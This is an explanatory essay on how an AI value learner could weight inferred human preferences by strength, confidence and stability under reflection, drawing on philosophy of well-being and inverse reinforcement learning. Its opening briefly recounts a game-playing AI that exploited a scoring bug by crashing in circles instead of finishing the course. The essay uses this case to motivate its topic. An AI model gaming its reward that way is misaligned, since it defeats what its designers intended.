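# How a value learner should weight inferred human preferences: strength, confidence and stability under reflection

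## What a value learner infers, and why its findings need weights

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from evidence about them and uses the result to guide its actions. Programmers who write down a goal by hand tend to leave something out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a boat-racing game in which an AI never finished the course because it had found a bug that earned a high score for crashing round in circles. A system that learns what people care about might avoid such mistakes. But people's preferences differ in how strong they are, how confidently people hold them, and whether people would still hold them after an hour's thought. Should those differences decide how much each preference counts?

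In one common design, the learner starts with many candidate utility functions. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for better, and so ranks all possible outcomes completely and consistently. The learner gives each candidate a probability, updates the probabilities as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. *Value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich, where the right destination depends on whether the customer is at home or at work. When the drone learns which, it updates its probabilities.

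Much of a value learner's evidence is behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning methods work backwards from what people do to the goals that would explain it. Chatbot developers rely more on ratings. People compare two answers, and the developers train a model to predict which one people will pick. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes human preferences as both what this training tries to model and the source of its data. A learner can also use what people say about themselves and facts about how their minds work. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, points out that wanting and liking have distinct neural processes, and that an intervention may suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala suggests, as an intuition, giving more weight to behaviour that we both want and like than to behaviour that we only want.

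### One evening, several preferences

Suppose an assistant runs Nadia's television. An episode has just ended at eleven at night, and the assistant must either start the next one or stop. On most nights Nadia watches until one, and she rates the late episodes highly. In January she told the assistant she wanted to be asleep by eleven. She is cross with herself most mornings.

The assistant has good evidence that she wants to watch and good evidence that she wants to sleep, and it cannot satisfy both. Let it score each option by how well it serves each preference. Starting the episode earns 10 for watching and 1 for sleep; stopping earns 2 for watching and 8 for sleep. If the two preferences count equally, starting wins by 11 to 10. If sleep counts double, stopping wins by 18 to 12. In general the learner computes

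V(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + …

where u is how well action *a* serves a preference and w is that preference's weight, the number that sets how much it counts.

An assistant that relies only on Nadia's past viewing gives her January statement a weight of zero. One that treats every finding alike gives each a weight of one, but equal weights can still favor one option. If it lists "sleep", "feel fresh at work" and "stay healthy" as separate entries, going to bed gets a total weight of three and watching television gets one.

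Pareto optimality, the obvious candidate for a general standard of good choice, excludes plain waste but doesn't determine how to weight the preferences. It rules out an option only if another would serve one preference better and none worse, so starting and stopping both pass. Armstrong argues in *A theory of human values* that Pareto optimality is the only general measure of optimality here, and that any linear combination of the preferences can meet it. The weights must be positive for this to hold.

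Nadia's case also differs from the sandwich drone's. Learning one missing fact would solve the drone's problem, but the assistant could know everything about Nadia and still face two real preferences that conflict.

### Why watching people is not enough

It is tempting to reply that Nadia's choices reveal the weights. When the two preferences collide she watches, so watching must matter more to her. The trouble is that her behaviour fits two stories:

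Either Nadia wants to watch more than she wants to sleep, and acts on it, or she wants to sleep more and fails to stop herself from watching.

Sotala describes a test in which a child is shown two trays, one with two treats and one with five, and receives the treats on the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five and so get two, even though they understand the rule. A value learner that assumed they were choosing competently would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

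Armstrong and Mindermann proved a formal version of this worry. They describe a person by two hidden parts. The first is a reward function R, which represents what the person wants by assigning numbers to what they do in each situation. The second is a "planner" p, which represents all the reasoning, good and bad, that turns those wants into actions. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, and a pair fits the person when p(R) = π. For any policy and *any* reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward is.

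More observation does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows π perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, also show that whatever the learner does, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that it cannot rule out.

Results of this kind usually lose their sting once one prefers simple explanations to contrived ones, and a planner that ignores its own goals looks contrived. The surprising part of the paper is that simplicity does not rescue the learner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By that measure three absurd pairs come out among the simplest that fit:

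- the person wants nothing and follows a script;
- the person wants, at each moment, exactly to do what they are doing;
- the person wants the reverse of everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

Worse, every sensible pair (p, R) has a counterpart (−p, −R), in which the person has the opposite wants and plans against them. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, and their programs differ in length by little more than two minus signs.

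They also hold that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, since it must encode, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this claim but label it a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of their case. A complicated pair might still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. The universe can also be divided into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The twin does not depend on the conjecture, though. An absurd pair does no harm to someone who only wants to predict Nadia, because it predicts her perfectly. But a value learner also acts on R, and the twins imply opposite actions.

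Later work narrows the gap by adding assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one can identify a person's rewards, up to a constant, by observing them in two sufficiently different environments, but the method relies on a model of how the person chooses. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) replace the usual assumption that people act almost optimally with the assumption that they improve with practice in specified ways. Some of the methods they study then have guarantees, and they prove that others can have none. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the goal is known and using it to learn how goals show up in behaviour. This works to the extent that people stray from their goals in the same way on other tasks.

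*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible sets of preferences would leave the same record, any procedure that uses only the record errs at least half the time in one of the two cases, however long the record grows. Reliable declarations of preference can distinguish the two cases. But Armstrong (2020) observes in *Learning human preferences* that an algorithm can treat statements as more behaviour to predict, without taking their content as information, much as a listener may treat a dishonest politician's speech. Believing Nadia's January statement over her viewing record therefore requires an assumption about when she speaks for herself.

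Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply them. People make them all the time. *Normative assumptions* gives the example of shoppers who pay more after seeing a random number, after a compliment from the vendor, or after a compliment they know the vendor is broadcasting to the world. The behaviour is the same each time, but its author would call the random-number case a bias, the broadcast case perfectly rational, and the private compliment something in between.

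Nadia's friends can still work out what she wants well enough, because they share assumptions with her and with each other. In Armstrong's hopeful scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let a learner make sense of everything else people have written about themselves. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences share so many brain processes that the learner makes mistakes wherever it has no labels. Either way, the choice of weights is one of the assumptions, because a learner that can't distinguish a want from a lapse by observing behaviour can't use behaviour to work out how much either should count.

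### The features that might set the weights

*Strength* is how much better the person judges one thing to be than another. *Confidence* is how sure the person is of that judgement. Nadia may think that a finished novel would matter enormously to her life but be quite unsure of this, while having no doubt that a warm bath is mildly pleasant. *Stability under reflection* is how far a preference, or the person's confidence in it, would survive new information and further thought. Lenman (2003) reports in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* that the philosopher Michael Smith distinguished these features in value judgements and called them importance, certitude and robustness.

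Stability under reflection is easy to confuse with stability over time, which only means giving the same answer when asked again. A person can give the same answer for forty years without ever thinking about the question.

The *learner's uncertainty* is a separate quantity that measures how unsure the AI is about what the person prefers. The assistant may be nearly certain that Nadia is torn about the novel, or know nothing about a conviction of hers that has never wavered. More evidence about Nadia should reduce the assistant's uncertainty, but it need not make her any surer of what she prefers.

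People also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have or act on. Sotala cites the standard example of a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. A meta-preference can endorse another preference to varying degrees, or reject it.

A utility function can represent how strong a preference is, but its single number per outcome does not show whether the person was sure of the preference or would still hold it tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, with the tools for representing strength on an interval scale, where differences are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius. A utility function also assumes that a person's preferences fit one ranking, and incoherent preferences do not. They may run in a circle, or reverse when the question is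 reworded. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values have no common measure.

### A candidate rule and two rivals

The most direct way to use all three features is to multiply them:

weight = strength × confidence × stability

with confidence and stability running from 0 to 1. Suppose that at eleven o'clock Nadia's wish to watch has strength 8, confidence 0.6 and stability 0.5, while her wish to sleep has strength 6 and scores 0.9 on both of the others. Watching gets a weight of 2.4 and sleep gets about 4.9. The learner's own uncertainty is not a fourth factor. If the assistant is unsure whether a strength is 8 or 4, it averages over the possibilities, as the drone does with destinations.

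If confidence is the probability that a judgement of value is right, and acting on a mistaken one gains nothing, then strength times confidence is the expected value of acting on it. Multiplying by stability as well is harder to justify. Nadia may be unsure because she suspects that further thought would change her mind, in which case the rule discounts her preference twice for the same doubt. The rule is also severe when stability is lowest, because it gives no weight to a wish that would not survive reflection at all, however strong that wish is today.

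One rival approach weights preferences by present strength alone, so watching wins by 8 to 6, and leaves any second thoughts to Nadia. This is close to current practice. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), methods that train AI systems on human comparisons assume that people's choices reflect their true preferences. The approach avoids overruling Nadia based on a guess about what she would think later, but it gives a craving the same weight as a considered aim of equal strength. Armstrong's scheme starts close to this, with weights proportional to intensity, and then uses meta-preferences to adjust them.

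The other rival is idealisation, in which the learner replaces what Nadia wants now with what she would want under better conditions, such as full information and clear thinking. Philosophers who hold a full-information account go further and say that those informed wants determine what is good for her. Idealisation can introduce new preferences, whereas the multiplication rule can only shrink the ones Nadia already has. If she were better informed, she might want something that isn't on the assistant's list, such as a different job with hours that let her stay up.

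## The dehydrated traveller: what a fully informed self would advise

*Moral Realism* (1986), by the philosopher Peter Railton, uses an invented traveller named Lonnie to show how much a person's wants can differ from what is good for them. Lonnie feels wretched in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach, and he craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, a common problem that tourists often can't detect from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Drinking plenty of clear fluid would soon make him feel better and even help with his homesickness, but he finds the thought distasteful.

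A learner using the multiplication rule might infer that Lonnie would lose his craving for milk after a short talk with a doctor. It could then give the craving a stability near zero and stop giving him milk. But it would have no basis for giving him clear fluids instead, because he has no existing desire for them that it could scale up. Full-information accounts fill this gap by appealing to what Lonnie would want if he were fully informed. Philosophers have raised serious objections to these accounts, some of which don't apply to the milk case.

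### From a better-informed desire to a better-informed adviser

On the simplest desire-based account, a thing is good for a person if the person wants it. Cases like Lonnie's are counterexamples, so philosophers revised the account to use what a person would want if better informed. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 trace this idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered identifying a man's future good with what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do.

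Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), turned the idea into a procedure: repeatedly and vividly exposing a desire to logic and the relevant facts. He called this cognitive psychotherapy, after treatments in which therapists confront patients with facts about what they are pursuing. He considered a desire rational if it survived. If someone wants to be a surgeon only because her parents admired surgeons, the desire might fade once she has thought hard about the work and where the desire came from. Brandt's test is close to a measure of stability under reflection, except that a desire either passes or fails.

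One could go further and count as good for Lonnie whatever he would want if he had complete information and perfect reasoning. But this improved Lonnie would have different needs. Muehlhauser and crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the session times, but whose fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes a deeper mismatch. A labourer's informed self might have learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems, but that self's eagerness to work on a hard problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

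To avoid this, Railton imagines A+, who is the actual person A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances and of the laws of nature. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition, rather than what A+ wants for himself. Lonnie-Plus isn't thirsty, but he knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie dislikes them.

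Michael Smith gives reasons for action the same structure and contrasts two models. On the example model, a person should do what her perfectly rational self would do. On the advice model, she should do what that self would want her to do as she actually is, flaws included. Smith borrows a case from Gary Watson in which a squash player, after a humiliating defeat, wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racket. If she were perfectly rational, she would feel no such urge and would walk over to shake his hand. But the actual player might well hit him if she got that close, so the better advice is to leave the court. Even David Sobel, a leading critic of such accounts, called the change "a step in the right direction", as Fumagalli notes in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025).

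Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make clear fluids good for him. These facts also explain why a well-informed adviser such as Lonnie-Plus would recommend the fluids, but the recommendation is not what makes them good. Railton compares a physicist who knows everything relevant about a uranium sample and gives a certain rate of decay a probability of one fifth. The probability is one fifth because of the physics, not because of the physicist's judgement. One could therefore in principle study the facts directly, and Railton suggests that a good enough theory of how desires vary with beliefs would make the imaginary adviser unnecessary.

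People also find out what is good for them without any such theory. In Railton's story, Lonnie gives in to his craving, drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up, a brand he knows from home, and drinks two lukewarm bottles. He buys more later and wakes up the next morning much better. After a few trips like this he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad, perhaps without ever learning why they work. Railton claims only modest reliability for this sort of trial and error, since a person can live a normal life and never discover some of his most basic interests.

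### An adviser who has lived every life

Lonnie-Plus has an easy job because he needs only some knowledge of physiology and a fair idea of what Lonnie likes. An adviser who had to rank all the lives open to Lonnie would need to know what each of them is like to live. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this requirement makes the approach unworkable.

Written reports would not tell the adviser enough, because some facts about a life can be learned only by living it. Living the lives one after another has a different problem, which is that each life changes the person who begins the next. Sobel's example, repeated in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), is the first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what another would have been like as a first. Changing the order of the lives would only change which experiences are spoiled.

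Sobel therefore considered a version in which a procedure erases each life from the adviser's memory before the next begins, and all the memories return at the end. Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarise two of his objections to it. First, the person who recovers the memories may have a very different outlook from the person who lived them. Suddenly remembering forty contented years in a monastery, alongside thousands of other lives, may be quite unlike having been content there. Second, the process might drive the adviser mad. Stipulating that the adviser stays sane may not help, since anyone enough like Lonnie to speak for him might go mad.

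Even a sane adviser's views would change over time, so Lonnie would have many advisers, some of whom disagree. Listening only to the adviser at one chosen moment looks arbitrary, but combining them requires weights for trading off one adviser's preferences against another's. Idealisation was supposed to determine what should count, but here it leaves the same weighting problem, now between advisers instead of desires.

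Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser who has known the best of all possible lives might see Lonnie's ordinary life the way a healthy person sees life after severe brain damage, and conclude that Lonnie would be better off dead. The comparison would be misleading, since Lonnie's life might be perfectly good.

Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995), reviewing that paper, explains her argument by comparing a choice of ice cream with a choice of character. Choosing licorice over peach does not change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. A normal person must already have a certain character to appreciate either life fully, so an adviser able to appreciate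 both would have to be too changeable to have a settled personality that could prefer one.

Rosati also argues that the advice may have no authority for the person who receives it. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathise with the friends to know what this is like for them. The woman lacks that ability, so she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the accounts by counting a person's ideals among her motives. If the woman already wishes she were kinder, the adviser's empathy reflects an ideal she holds, but this defence doesn't help if she has no such ideal.

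Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine the adviser leads to vexing problems, not that the adviser is impossible. He also suggests that Rosati might accept an account in which "full information" means everything the person is capable of knowing. A defender could add that an ideal adviser need not have a human being's poor memory or fragile sanity. But each improvement makes the adviser less like Lonnie, and Don Loeb, another critic, doubted that the wishes of someone so different could bear on the original person's good at all. The defender therefore has difficulty describing an adviser who is capable enough to compare the lives and still enough like Lonnie to speak for him.

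The objections also set a high standard, because they target theories that define a person's good as what an adviser would say. Such a definition must give a plausible answer in every case, whereas advice used only to estimate a person's good can occasionally be wrong or missing. For example, an adviser who cannot rank a monk's life against a trader's can still rank water above milk for a dehydrated man. Muehlhauser and crazy88 make this point about coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

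### The same facts, presented differently

Even an adviser who held all the facts would have to present them in some form. A man who wants steak for dinner could learn how the cow died from a sentence, a table of statistics or a film shot in the slaughterhouse. All three could be accurate, and his wish for steak might survive the first two but not the film. *Brandt's Definition of Good* (Velleman, 1988) argues against Brandt that the same facts can be represented in many ways, which move people differently, so "what he would want after exposure to the facts" may have no single answer. Brandt's requirement of vividness doesn't solve this problem, because some facts are easier to present vividly than others.

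Loeb raised a related problem in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995). People's judgements of what is good keep changing as they learn more, and it could take several lifetimes to learn enough. If full information meant only the science of the day, what is good for a person would change as science advanced.

Railton anticipated some of this. Most people can say how Lonnie's wants would change if he learned one thing, such as what milk would do to him. A large change in belief could consist of many such small ones, so it might be possible to work out the desires of Lonnie-Plus one step at a time. That works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which Railton admits is a big "if". He also warns that giving people the information and abilities they would need might disturb the desires one hoped to measure. He says this calls for caution but doesn't take it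 as grounds for scepticism, since merely asking people about their preferences tends to affect the answers too.

These arguments apply even to a learner that never idealises anyone and only scores preferences for stability. To predict whether Nadia's wish to watch another episode would survive reflection, the assistant must assume something about what she reflects on, how vividly, and in what order. The score is informative about her if the wish would survive almost any fair presentation of the facts, or almost none, but if it would survive half of them, a score of 0.5 partly reflects the presentations. Joe Carlsmith has since argued much more forcefully that one person may have many equally good idealised selves.

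### Why a subjectivist should idealise at all

David Enoch asked a more basic question in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel sets out in detail. Subjectivists believe that a person's desires *make* things good for her, rather than merely indicating what is good, so why should they look past the desires she actually has?

Enoch compares improving someone's desires to maintaining a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to clean the watch and charge its batteries, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and cleaning would be pointless. Similarly, improving Lonnie's desires makes sense if they track an independent good, but if they create his good, his wish for milk has as much authority as any other wish he could have.

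Enoch considers several replies a subjectivist might make. One is that idealised desires give more plausible answers. Enoch responds that many theories could give plausible answers, and that patching a theory until it does so is ad hoc. Another is that people ordinarily try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, in independent facts about value. He allows one exception, for subjectivists who openly set out to revise ordinary thinking about value. Sobel observes that this exception covers many of the best-known defenders of idealisation, including Railton and Brandt.

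Sobel's own, simpler answer is that the improved desire does have independent facts to track, but they are facts about what the options would be like, not about which of them is good. A desire that rests on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case toothpaste has spoiled the first one. These steps are meant only to help her taste the ice cream properly, and the testers can take them without any view about which flavour she ought to prefer.

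Enoch might still insist that a good must connect with the person as she is. Sobel thinks a good can connect with her even if she doesn't want it yet. For example, someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it can benefit from eating some. Visitors to a town ask people with similar tastes where to eat, and don't feel that the answers threaten who they are.

This seems a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies less idealisation than Railton's account contains. It supports giving Lonnie an accurate picture of milk and water, but gives no reason to change him in ways that don't improve that picture. Sobel also concedes that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot give an accurate forecast, so the difficulty about first kisses returns. The 2009 paper defends the purpose of idealising but does not claim to answer the objections of 1994.

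A value learner does not have to settle whether desires create a person's good or only track it, because it has a reason to use informed desires either way. Sobel's argument supplies the reason if desires create that good. If they only track it, information helps them track it more accurately.

### Advice a person could accept

Shemmer points out that the advice model has the adviser want things for Lonnie but supplies no standard for choosing them. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't make cleaning it good for the neighbour. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means promoting the person's good, which is what the account is meant to define.

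Shemmer tests several repairs on the example of a man who is about to drink bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, because he thinks it is gin. In the first, the adviser simply wants him to stop wanting the drink. But the man wanted it a moment ago and has learned nothing since, so the adviser is hoping for a sudden, inexplicable change in his psychology. In the second, the adviser imagines him with all the adviser's own information. The two are then the same person again, and what is good for the mathematician is counted as good for the labourer. The man might change his mind on hearing that his informed self wants him to, but the adviser still needs a reason for wanting it.

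Shemmer's surviving version adds that ground by allowing the adviser to want the man to have a desire only if it would be rational for the man to adopt it on learning of the advice. That requires a justification that the man, or someone he has reason to trust, could in principle understand.

If the traveller's glass contains petrol, his adviser can justify telling him not to drink it, because he could test the liquid and he already wants to stay alive. But if he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his adviser has tried vanilla and wants him to have that, Shemmer holds that the adviser cannot justify the advice. The adviser's pleasure in vanilla caused a new preference, which does not connect with anything the traveller already wants. Nor would it help for the adviser to report that vanilla gives a delight the traveller already knows and seeks, since nobody could check that the two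 delights feel the same. On this view, the adviser can justify only corrections about the means to a person's existing goals, based on facts that other people could verify.

This repair has a considerable drawback, which is that it conflicts with intuitions about what is good for people. Shemmer describes a man in the mood for an action film who goes to the new Bond film. It is a decent action film, but watching it makes him long for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. He would have loved a drama, and most people would say that it would have been better for him, yet no checkable fact about the Bond film could have justified changing his mind beforehand. In a harsher example, a man hates homosexuals, but his informed self was once stranded with one for two weeks, lost the prejudice, and became convinced that it had been holding back the man's happiness. The man himself would conclude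 that his adviser had lost his mind. Shemmer accepts that the repaired account can't deliver the intuitive verdict in either case, and leaves readers to give up either the account or the intuitions.

Sobel uses the ice cream case as a model of legitimate idealisation, and Shemmer uses it as an example of idealisation that fails. The disagreement is about whether the man already wants something that vanilla would give him. Shemmer rejects the obvious suggestion that he wants to enjoy his ice cream, whatever the flavour, because a desire-based account is supposed to explain what pleasure is and so can't take a desire for pleasure for granted. That is a fair demand on a definition, but a value learner isn't defining pleasure. It has plenty of evidence that people buy ice cream to enjoy it, and it can offer the man a taste of vanilla.

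Shemmer's condition is also more convincing as a rule about helping people than as a theory of what is good for them. Whether anyone could have persuaded the man that a drama would make him happy plausibly affects whether a machine should exchange his ticket without asking, but it does not seem to affect whether the drama would make him happy.

Fumagalli also retreats from the ideal self, but less far. He distinguishes actual preferences, which people happen to have, from informed preferences, which they can form from accurate information and considered judgement. Ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli gives up ideal preferences as an untenable extreme and defends informed ones, which can be incomplete and even partly inconsistent. How much a person needs to know can depend on the choice.

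Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden reply that this still presupposes an "inner rational agent", a consistent self beneath the inconsistent one, for which psychology provides no evidence. Fumagalli answers that nobody needs to assume such a self, and points to an approach that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed. They treat option A as better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available. If the person's choices vary with irrelevant features of the situation, it is indeterminate which option is better, unless some of those choices were demonstrable mistakes. In Bernheim's later work, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options, given the information available, and would otherwise have chosen differently. By this standard, Lonnie's choice of milk is a mistake only if he could have found out about dehydration, perhaps from a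 guidebook.

Another objection is that investigators can reconstruct a person's informed preferences in several conflicting ways. Fumagalli grants that this happens but thinks critics exaggerate it. If the amount people will pay for something depends on how a seller frames the offer, an economist may still be able to put plausible lower and upper limits on it. A learner could treat the strength of a preference the same way, using a range of weights instead of a single one. Often the same action will be best for every weight in the range.

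Fumagalli is less persuasive on why satisfying informed preferences should *constitute* welfare. He argues partly that satisfying them tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". If something other than the preferences measures those payoffs, then, as with Enoch's watch, the preferences are only evidence of welfare. Fumagalli can reply that the payoffs consist in people achieving their own goals, as some of his examples suggest. His argument would then be strongest where information helps people get what they already want.

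### Correcting a score without changing a weight

Lonnie's craving combines two wishes he would recognise as his own. He wants his stomach to settle and something familiar to drink. Suppose a learner gives the first wish a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, and scores each drink from 0 to 10 for how well it serves each wish.

| Drink | Settles stomach, as Lonnie believes | Settles stomach, in fact | Familiar | Total on Lonnie's beliefs | Total on the facts |
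|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 8 | 0 | 10 | 26 | 10 |
| Water | 2 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 18 |
| 7-Up | 4 | 9 | 8 | 16 | 26 |

Milk wins easily if we go by Lonnie's beliefs, but on the facts it comes last and 7-Up comes first, because 7-Up settles his stomach and reminds him of home. Both weights are the same in each ranking. A mistake about means is a mistake about a score, so the learner can correct it without changing any weight. It doesn't need to model Lonnie-Plus or invent a desire for clear fluids. After correcting the score, it should not also mark milk down as unstable, since the craving was unstable only because of the same false belief.

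This is much safer than imagining a transformed person, though the learner must still tell ends from means. If Nadia watches television to relax, a warm bath might do as well, but not if she wants to know how the story ends. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which it is. The learner can reduce the risk by giving people the information before acting on it. If Lonnie hears that he is dehydrated and reaches for the 7-Up, he has confirmed the correction himself. If he still asks for milk, he may want it for its own sake.

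Missing experience is harder to correct from outside, but it is often easy to supply. The man can taste a spoonful of vanilla or watch the first fifteen minutes of a film and form his own preference, so the learner need not guess what a better-informed version of him would feel. This works only where he can go back to what he had before, so he can't try out parenthood this way.

When a choice would change the person, the learner can't fit the adviser's wishes into its calculation. The labourer's informed self might want to do mathematics with a strength of 9, but the labourer doesn't want to do it at all, and scaling a strength of 0 always gives 0. To act on the adviser's wish, the learner would have to replace the labourer's preferences with those of a man who doesn't exist, and Sobel and Rosati have given good reasons to doubt that there is a single such man to consult. The learner can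 still tell the labourer that some people come to love mathematics, and if he already wishes he were more curious, it can weight that wish like any other.

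## Three features of a value judgement: how important, how sure, how robust

Lonnie was wrong about milk, but he was sure that a settled stomach was worth having. People can also be unsure about their ends, as Nadia is about her novel. Smith's *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2004, first published in 2002) argues that value judgements vary in three independent ways and desires in only two. If so, a value learner that records only what people desire, and how strongly, leaves out part of what they think.

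The three features of a value judgement are strength, confidence and stability under reflection, or robustness. Smith calls strength *importance*, which helps distinguish it from the strength of a desire, meaning how strongly the desire motivates the person who has it. Philosophers disagree about whether the strength of a desire can be used to measure how important the person thinks the desired thing is.

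Each feature can change while the others stay the same. Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, describes someone who has no more doubt about the wrongness of lying than about the wrongness of torturing the innocent, but judges torture to be much worse, so only importance differs. Tresan (2003), in *Commentary on Michael Smith's "Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation"*, gives an example in which confidence differs. Mary thinks a certain amount of autonomy and a certain amount of pleasure are equally good, but she is surer that the pleasure is good at all.

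Robustness can also change while the other two features stay the same. Someone who has seen little evidence may think it very unlikely that insects have moral rights. After a lot of reading, she may think it just as unlikely, but it would take much more evidence to change her view. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use this case in *Metaethical Implications*, along with that of a person who is always sure of her moral opinions but never stable in them, because she switches them according to which newspaper she reads.

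Smith defines robustness as the stability of a person's confidence. Makins points out that judgements of importance can shift too. Someone who reads about the successes of non-violent protest may come to think political activism is more important, and also feel surer of that judgement.

Confidence and importance both affect what it makes sense to do. As Lenman puts Smith's point, great confidence in something minor sometimes outweighs faint confidence in something major, and sometimes the reverse is true. Multiplying confidence by importance allows for both results. Being 90% sure of a good worth 2 gives 1.8, which is more than the 1 given by being 10% sure of a good worth 10. At 30% sure, the larger good gives 3 and outweighs the smaller one.

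### Why a desire seems to have too little room

Smith used the three features to attack non-cognitivism, the view that value judgements are desires or something like them. Cognitivists think value judgements are beliefs, and a belief can have all three features. A person can be more or less sure that something is valuable, believe it has more or less value, and revise the belief more or less easily in response to new information. In Smith's version, which uses the advice model, the belief is about what your ideal self would advise, and your confidence in the value judgement is simply your confidence about that advice.

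A desire has only two features, its strength and its stability over time. Stability can represent robustness, which leaves strength to represent both importance and confidence. Makins contrasts a confident judgement that telling the truth is slightly good with a hesitant judgement that it is extremely good. These are different states of mind, but if each is just a desire to tell the truth, the two desires might be equally strong.

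A learner has this problem whatever value judgements turn out to be. Suppose Nadia is certain that an evening class would be worth 3 to her. Her brother thinks it would be worth 10 to him if it suits him and nothing if it doesn't, and he thinks there is a 30% chance that it will. If their desires match the expected worth of the class, they want it equally. A learner that stores a 3 for each of them will correctly predict what they would pay for it today. But a free trial lesson would be no use to Nadia and might be very useful to her brother, and the stored numbers don't show this difference.

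It is also coherent for one number to merge the two features in this way. *Desire Expectation Invariance* shows that theses that tie rational desires closely to expectations of goodness are consistent with Bayesian decision theory, provided that the contents of statements about value are not fixed. So a record of desires can be good for predicting choices and still lack the information the learner needs to decide whether to ask a question before acting.

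### Wanting to want

We can find more structure in desires about desires. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, took valuing something to be desiring to desire it, so an addict who wants not to want a drug desires it without valuing it. This account involves two desires, each with its own strength. The strength of the second-order desire could represent how confident the person is, and the strength of the first-order desire how important she thinks the thing is.

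Lenman reports that Smith rejected this proposal for two reasons. First, the assignment looks arbitrary, because nothing seems to rule out swapping the roles. Second, it gives the wrong results about motivation. A man might strongly want to have a faint desire for a tidy desk, and weakly want to have an overwhelming desire for justice. He doesn't have either of those desires yet, so only his second-order desires can move him. He would always put the tidy desk first, however important he thought justice was.

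MacAskill and colleagues add that confidence runs from 0 to 1, but nobody knows what it would mean to desire something completely. They also describe a demon who will harm your family unless you desire always to keep your promises. You would then badly want that desire, but you would be no surer that you have reason to keep every promise. More ordinary cases are common. For example, a junior manager may badly want to like golf because her boss plays it, without thinking golf has any value in itself.

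Tresan defends a version of the idea using a choice between autonomy and pleasure. Choosing autonomy has a value of 10 if autonomy is good and 0 if it isn't, while choosing pleasure has a value of 9 either way. Mary thinks autonomy is slightly better than pleasure, but she should choose pleasure unless she is more than 90% confident that autonomy is good. Someone who treats importance as strength of desire must explain how Mary can desire autonomy more and still choose pleasure. Tresan suggests that she also has desires to *act on* her desires, and that she chooses pleasure because her desire to act on her desire for pleasure is much stronger than her desire to act on her desire for autonomy.

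This avoids the trouble with the tidy desk, because Mary has all the desires in question. It is less clear how the pulls should combine. If they add, someone who is certain that a trivial thing is good will be pulled toward it too strongly. Multiplying them prevents this, because certainty about something worth 1 never makes it worth more than 1.

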